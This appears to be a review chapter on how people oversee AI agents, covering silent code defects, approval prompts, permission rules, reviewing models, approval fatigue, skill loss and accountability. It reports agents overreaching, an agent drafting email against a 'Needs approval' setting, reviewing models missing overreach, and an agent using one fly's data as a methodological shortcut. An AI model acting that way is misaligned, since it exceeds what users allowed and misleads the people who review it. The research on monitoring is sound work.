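### A coding agent with silent defects

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 36 participants received correct code, code with a visible defect and code with a silent one. A comment with each failed check pointed out the visible defects, but nothing flagged the silent ones. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

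Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 75% of the silent defects in a billing task but only 8% in another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

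Few participants had simply trusted the checks. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but would not have exposed this. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, people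 had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not realise what it meant.

A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed a correct task in between. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from six. Even if the tasks were independent, the true rates could plausibly range from about 29% to 71% in the first case and from below 1% to 41% in the second.

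Another reason for caution is that fading alertness alone would not explain the drop to 9%. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so the rate should have returned to about that level. One success after a failure may have reassured people too much, or the low figure may be partly chance. The comparison remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, but they regard it as suggestive and call for larger studies.

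### What do the aids cost, and whom do they help?

Sources were the most promising aid in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but people who had them spent longer on each question. When the AI was wrong, people with sources and no explanation spent half a minute (more than 50%) longer per question than people with neither. When it was right, sources added about 11 seconds. People who clicked on a source took 2.11 minutes per question, roughly twice as long as those who had links but didn't click on them.

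Checking and correcting AI output takes time. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have led participants to catch the defects they missed. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. In another comparison, software took about one minute to produce a first draft of the note for a 15-minute consultation. An employer who counts only the drafting time will overestimate how much time the system saves.

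Forcing people to think may take little time per decision, but the time adds up. A 30-second wait before each of the caseworker's 180 letters would take an hour and a half of her six-hour day, although she could spend it reading the application. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who said they enjoy mental effort gained most. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who made the best choice of both ingredients rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who gained most also liked and trusted these designs less than the ordinary ones, so an office that let staff switch them off might lose much of the benefit. The researchers suggested using such designs only for the few decisions they are likely to improve. For the caseworker, those might be letters where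 two income records disagree.

Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than familiarity with AI for spotting errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits the mammography study, where experience also reduced the damage from wrong advice. Participants who often used agents were no better at finding the defects than those who rarely did. This is a problem for organisations that use AI to let less skilled staff do harder work, because those staff are the least able to check its output.

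Feedback may help people direct their checks better. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 28% of the silent defects before they saw their results at the halfway point, and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but more of those checks produced evidence of the defect, and more people understood what they found. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback. The participants' confidence hardly changed, so they did not become noticeably better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

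## Do approval prompts and permission rules stop agents from overstepping?

An agent that books a trip may also buy travel insurance that the user didn't ask for. Developers have three main ways to keep an agent within its user's request. The agent can show an approval prompt to request the user's permission before each action. A second AI model can review each action and let it run, block it or pass it to the user. Or the user can set permission rules in advance, for example that the agent may read the calendar, must ask before spending money and may never delete a file. Products often combine these methods.

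Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every proposal pursued at least one of three aims: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieved all three.

Four of the five commercial agents relied at least partly on frequent prompts. The usual alternative was review by a model, which users could barely see or adjust. When the researchers set one of Claude's email permissions to "Needs approval", Claude still created a draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. The products were better than the proposals at letting users change or withdraw a permission later, which only six of the 21 proposals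 clearly allowed.

### A day with seven unrequested actions

In August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three designs in a trial of 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day, which included sorting email and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested.

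One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model let eight actions run and left each participant to decide the other ten. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% with model review and 39.6% with standing rules. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with per-action approval remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all of the necessary actions, so standing rules did not compensate by letting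 more useful work through.

| Unrequested action | Approved when people decided every action | Approved with model review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
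| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The model passed all seven of these actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The trial therefore cannot show how well a model would block overreach by itself. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people better at blocking overreach in such a short session.

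### Why did standing rules block less?

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. In this group the agent attempted 245 overreaching actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 went to the participants as prompts. They approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

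If these participants had approved 40% of prompts, as the people who decided on every action did, instead of 67%, their group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, much the same as per-action approval. The two approval rates are not fully comparable, because the strictest participants had used "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But this cannot explain the shortfall, because the 39.6% of overreach the group blocked overall includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Yan could not establish the cause. People who have just set rules may feel protected and take less care over prompts, but the trial did not test this.

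The broad categories partly explain why people chose "ask". A requested airport ride and an unrequested lounge pass both cost money, so neither "allow" nor "never" suits both. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples from each category. When they gave different answers to the two, they later chose "ask" for that category in 53 of 66 cases. But no task required the agent to read private information, so "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions there without blocking any task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They did not know what the day would bring and may have wanted to decide when a request came up.

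Overreach in this trial meant any action outside the request, even one the participant might have wanted. Some participants may have been glad that the agent called the airport. Approval is harder to defend in the 56 cases where the agent asked to do something that the participant had earlier said it should never do. Participants approved 24 of these requests, though they may have been more relaxed because no real money or private messages were at stake. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a company that surveyed its users would not have discovered that one design protected them less.

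Setting rules also saved little time. Participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. But when Yan included the time they spent on the rules, they finished only about 13 seconds sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving should grow over months of use, because people set the rules only once.

### Does a more informative prompt help?

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which can look harmless without its history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

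The researchers tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, which gave 960 decisions. The plain prompt briefly described the action. The detailed prompt added specifics such as the exact file and recipient. The full log also gave the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order. The organised screen contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and summed up their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The volunteer still had to judge whether this broke the instructions.

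| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
| Organised screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

The rise in d′, calculated from the pooled counts, means that people with more information were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. They were also more willing to refuse. If people with the plain prompt had been as willing to refuse as those with the organised screen, but no better at telling the requests apart than they were, they would have approved about 33% of the unsafe requests and refused 21% of the safe ones. People with the organised screen approved 24% of the unsafe requests and refused 14% of the safe ones.

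Most of the improvement came from adding information. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so organising the facts may have made no difference to safety. The organised screen saved about five seconds per decision. It did not help people catch violations that depended on several steps, where they approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

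These volunteers made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. An ordinary user sees far more prompts and far fewer unsafe ones, and people miss rare problems more often than common ones. The informative screens were also more tiring to use. Volunteers took twice as long with the organised screen as with the plain prompt and rated the work considerably more demanding.

### Approval fatigue

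People who face many permission prompts may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a rate of 97.1% for one week's use of Amazon's coding agent. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review model approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

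Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, and in each session it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943.

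The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also testing a feature of its own product. But real users seem to judge some requests more carefully than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that the true share who had become less careful is higher. Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests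 to change files, delete them or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that software should not treat them as a lasting preference. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that an agent could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower standing rule, such as always allowing messages to one person. If the user had been clicking without reading, the rule would keep allowing actions the user never considered. Yan would have the user confirm the rule first, but a tired user may click through that request as well.

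Users of coding agents often write permission rules that are far too broad, the opposite of what happened in Yan's trial. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A programmer may face hundreds of prompts and has more reason to get rid of them than Yan's participants, who faced 18 actions at most.

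*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents that had deleted, overwritten or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking. In 31, there was a prompt, but it did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program contains to run. In another report, a user switched off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

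People who lose their files are more likely to post about it than people whose agents cause no problems, so the reports cannot show how often agents cause damage. Prompts might not have prevented the damage in the 80 cases where the agent did not need approval, because the users might have approved the harmful action anyway.

### Fewer prompts and more unseen actions

Companies have responded by moving routine approvals from users to models. Model review is now the default in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and in late October 2026 the company began making it the default in most Claude apps. Amazon added model review to its coding agent in November.

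The reviewing model saves the user a lot of attention. In an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI, an agent took 10,000 actions, 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. At 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' organised screen, 720 decisions would take the user more than six and a half hours, while three would take less than two minutes. A company could therefore show the user much more about each of those three.

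The drawback is that the user sees almost nothing else. The reviewing model never examines the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit. It also makes mistakes about the actions it does examine. OpenAI's model correctly refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's model missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, or about nine.

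In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the change's recorded history. The user knows better than any model what they agreed to, but if the model wrongly infers consent, the user is not asked and has no chance to correct the mistake.

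Anthropic says that model review should not replace careful human review of critical systems. For everyday use, though, model review should be compared with people who approve nearly everything. Among sessions flagged by its safety checks, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with model review. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap, but its direction matches the result of the experiment with planted commands.

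Making actions reversible can also reduce the number of prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and asks during the work only about access to sensitive files. In 11 tests with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, users had fewer interruptions and the agents succeeded as often as before. This approach doesn't help once an agent has sent an email or read a password. The user also has to read the final list of changes, which can be long.

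Automatic blocking can handle some of the remaining cases if the software has a good record of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues used the system behind their organised screen to block requests that broke the user's instructions. In 120 test runs, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to six, while its completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. When the record had gaps and the system blocked everything it could not assess, agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest passing such cases to a person, with a clear statement of what is missing.

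The evidence favours saving approval prompts for actions that are hard to undo and showing the relevant history with each one, but none of these trials tested that combination over weeks of real work. Hossain and colleagues varied the information but gave each person only 12 requests, and Anthropic's testers saw many ordinary prompts. A benefit office could try the combination by requiring a caseworker's approval only for refusals, showing the full file with each one, and checking a sample of grants for underpayments.

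## How do people supervise agents at work, and do their skills last?

Approving an agent's actions is only a small part of supervising it at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents every day. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight work.

The first is control in advance, which means setting limits and giving standing instructions before handing over a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept improving a file that explained the project to the agent. Others left the default settings alone, and one used an agent that a different team had set up and didn't know who had chosen its model.

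In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer splits a large job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and, hours later, a conflicting one in another.

The developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never looked closely at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and they noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

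The developers talked most about later review, when they check the finished code, and found it harder than reviewing their own work. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because they hadn't written the code. Developers also had to do another full review after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts too. How carefully they reviewed depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

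### The shortcuts developers take

The developers used four shortcuts in later review. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd, and they trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

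Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair, but relying on passed tests looks risky because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment failed to fix most of the defects that the supplied checks had missed. One interviewed developer wanted to go further and have people review only the tests, never the code, provided the tests capture everything the software should do. That is hard to guarantee.

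The interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed. The developers came mostly from Microsoft, and most had generous budgets for using agents. They also delegated fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agent as it worked.

Agents have since been working alone for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which summarises a study from February 2026, reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. New users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they stop approving each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments. By August,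 according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about commands. These are the company's own figures, and they describe programmers, so they are weak evidence of how a caseworker would behave.

### A right answer from the wrong method

An agent can also reach an acceptable result in an unacceptable way. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers give agents ordinary research tasks, then examine the results and the records of how the agents worked. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the room for error between what a person asks for, what the agent plans and what it does.

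In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average speed for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

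Suppose five flies move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, so the shortcut of using only the third fly's speed gives the right answer. If the third fly in the next group is ill and moves at only 2, while the others move as before, the average is 8.4 but the shortcut gives 2. Even in the first group, the shortcut leaves out the spread from 4 to 16, which the researchers need to judge whether a difference between light and dark could be due to chance.

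Another task was to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The data sometimes passed between the programming languages Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1. If an agent ignores the difference, every label shifts by one frame. The code runs and the graph looks plausible, but the labels are wrong around the moments when the foot lifts or lands. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo could quickly check for larger mistakes by looking at whether the lines for the two legs rose and fell in turn. This check would miss a one-frame shift because the lines would still alternate.

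More detailed instructions might prevent some of these errors, but the team disagreed about how much to specify. A short prompt gave the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a long one added intermediate steps and ready-made code. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt, but running it cost more. The long prompt also made success harder to interpret, because the scientists had already done much of the thinking. Ordinary users don't need to test the agent's ability, but writing a long prompt takes up time that the agent was supposed to save.

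### The irony of automation

The biologists could recognise the faulty method because they knew how to do the analysis themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. When a machine takes over the routine work, operators can lose such knowledge through lack of practice and lose track of what is going on, yet they remain responsible for the rare failures, which can demand the most skill.

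Suppose the benefit office's agent handles ordinary applications for two years and passes on only those with conflicting income figures. The caseworker now gets the hardest cases and no longer practises on the easy ones. A colleague hired last year may never have worked out an applicant's income by hand. With a more reliable agent, both would step in less often and get even less practice.

The best-established evidence on whether skills last comes from pilots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research from 2014 in which automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. People who oversee agents need much the same abilities.

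Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise an agent spend less time looking for evidence and solving problems, so they get worse at both. These supervisors then rely more on shortcuts and approve plans because the explanations sound fluent. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success when they train the next model, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than good. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and they ran no trial of their own to test any of the argument.

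Their argument covers several effects that are easy to confuse. A tired caseworker may miss an error on Friday that she would catch on Monday, but if she has lost the skill, she will miss it on Monday too. Her new colleague may miss it because he never learned the skill. Rest would help only with tiredness, so evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others.

### What people report about their own skills

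Much of the evidence is self-reported. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI. Any useful tool reduces effort, and a survey like this cannot show whether people could still do the work unaided. Some of the recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) were reluctant to do tasks by hand or found it difficult, though reluctance does not show that they were unable to do them. Some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of their job without AI.

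Self-reports can also hide skill loss. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that practitioners often play down how much their skills have faded, and that working with AI can feel like practice even to people who could no longer do the task alone.

Other workers report the opposite. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and developers said they had learned new skills with AI. Both kinds of report may be accurate. The developer who released a feature in Go had done something new, but admitted to being unable to judge the language.

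Some surveys find that people who use AI heavily do worse on measures of critical thinking. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that such snapshots do not establish a decline, because people who already find critical thinking hard may use AI more. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study of brain activity during essay writing. As *Brainrot* (2026) describes it, writers who had more outside help showed weaker brain connectivity, and those who used AI also did worse on linguistic and behavioural measures over four months. Lower brain activity during an assisted task shows that people are thinking less at that moment, not that they have lost the ability.

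### Do doctors get worse without AI?

Studies of colonoscopy measure skill more directly, because the same doctors examine patients both with and without AI. The doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

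Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
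| Norway, experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But although the days with AI were chosen at random, patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* note that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

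The detection rate in the Polish examinations with AI, reported in Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills*, was also below the level before AI. Either the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI helped them, or something else lowered detection in every examination. The rate with AI was about three percentage points from each of the other two rates, and either gap could be due to chance.

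Critics also object that two other measures in the Polish study did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination dropped by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This is about as large in proportion as the main result, so it hardly counts against a decline. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, which is more reassuring, but the study was too small to rule out a fall of nearly half.

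In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before AI, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's interval runs from 47% to 11% lower. The intervals overlap, so both results could reflect the same modest decline.

The studies also tested different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, whose team included one of the Polish study's researchers, suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones. Its inexperienced doctors also had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues,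 found that unaided detection held up over three years, but added practice could have hidden a loss there too. Overall, the colonoscopy evidence fits a short-term lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill.

### Skills that people never learn

Experiments give clearer evidence about learning. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Without AI, everyone then took a quiz on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. The AI group scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster. Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so the finding goes against the company's commercial interest.

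Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged between 24% and 39%. The people who scored highest had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. They took about 24 minutes, compared with 19.5 for people who handed over the whole task. But participants chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure the effects of years of such work.

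*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better while they had generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that results vary widely with how people interact with the AI, and that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies' usage data cannot settle this because they don't show what people could do without AI.

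Oversight may suffer more if new staff never learn the skills than if experienced staff's skills fade. The experienced doctors and the biologists had learned their work before AI arrived. If an organisation gives its newest staff agents from the first day, it may have nobody to replace its experienced overseers when they retire.

### Does it matter if skills fade?

Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They say nobody has yet demonstrated the better-behaved models that some people expect to make oversight unnecessary.

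A harder objection is that people were never very good at some of these checks. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the reviewing model stopped far more of them than the testers did. Where software does a check that much better, losing the human skill does little harm as long as the software keeps working and somebody can tell when it does not. Commenting on the Polish study, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said some would ask "who cares if more cancer is identified", while others would answer that a biased system without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

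An organisation therefore needs to decide which skills to preserve. Shen and Tamkin expect that as AI writes more code, remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less, but reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts will remain important for supervising it. The scientists in the biology laboratory could let an agent write the code for a graph, but somebody still has to know that each fly needs its own average.

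### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They also recommend enforced breaks, shorter shifts, and planted errors, with rest or retraining for overseers who miss them. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring as surveillance. They favour designs that make people think before accepting advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in a meal-planning experiment, but did not measure whether people kept their skills over months.

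The Polish clinics came close to testing rotation by accident. After AI arrived, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the analysis, or 47%, without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, doing almost half of the work unaided was not enough to prevent it over three months. Doctors who used AI every time might have declined further, but the study had no such group. The Norwegian results are consistent with the idea that a longer period without AI restores a lost skill. However, nobody measured those doctors' unaided detection during the months they used AI, so they may not have lost any skill.

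A fair test would randomly assign staff to different amounts of unaided work and compare how many errors they catch a year later. The benefit office could test half a day a week, which would take a tenth of a caseworker's time and leave 90 of the agent's drafts for someone else to check. Her unaided decisions would also show whether she can still work out an applicant's income herself.

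## Who must answer when a generative system causes harm?

Suppose a caseworker at the benefit office asks a chatbot for a short, friendly letter refusing a pensioner's application. The letter states a 60-day limit for appeals, but the real limit is 30 days. The pensioner has a good case but appeals on day 45, which is too late. One company built the language model behind the chatbot. A software firm adapted it for benefit offices and connected it to the city's rulebook. The caseworker wrote the prompt and posted the letter.

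All three contributed to the mistake. The developer had trained the model on text that included other cities' rules, the firm's software dropped the last page of the rulebook because the file was too long, and the caseworker did not look up the deadline. The letter would probably have been right if any one of them had acted differently, so knowing the causes does not settle who must answer for the mistake. The word "responsibility" covers several ideas that need to be distinguished here.

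| Idea | What it means | In the case of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Someone's action or omission helped to bring about the harm | True of the developer, the firm and the caseworker |
| Blame | Someone acted wrongly or carelessly and had a fair chance to do better | Plausible for the firm if it never tested long rulebooks, weak for a caseworker with two minutes per letter |
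| Legal liability | The law makes someone pay compensation or face a penalty, sometimes without any fault | The city might owe the pensioner money even if nobody there was careless |
| Accountability | Someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a party that can judge it and impose consequences | The head of the office answers to the council, and the firm may answer to the city under its contract |

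The city could quietly pay the pensioner without anyone explaining what went wrong, or the head of the office could explain everything to the council and turn out to deserve no blame.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

This meaning of accountability comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he called the party that must explain itself the actor, and the party that can question and judge it the forum. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or the press. It must be able to punish the actor, even if it chooses not to, whether formally, such as with a fine, or informally, such as through bad publicity. A company that publishes a frank report on its own mistakes is being open, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the report and act on the answers.

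Bovens had public officials in mind, but Maranke Wieringa applied Bovens's scheme to algorithms in *What to Account for When Accounting for Algorithms* (2020), a review of 242 publications. An algorithmic system has several actors, including the managers who commission it, the developers who build it and the people who use it. They may answer to different forums for what they did before, during and after its use. Wieringa also distinguished an account of one part of a system from an account of the whole. In the example, the software firm can explain how its program shortens long files. Explaining how a shortened file, a model trained on other cities' rules and a vague prompt together produced "60 days" would require records from all three parties.

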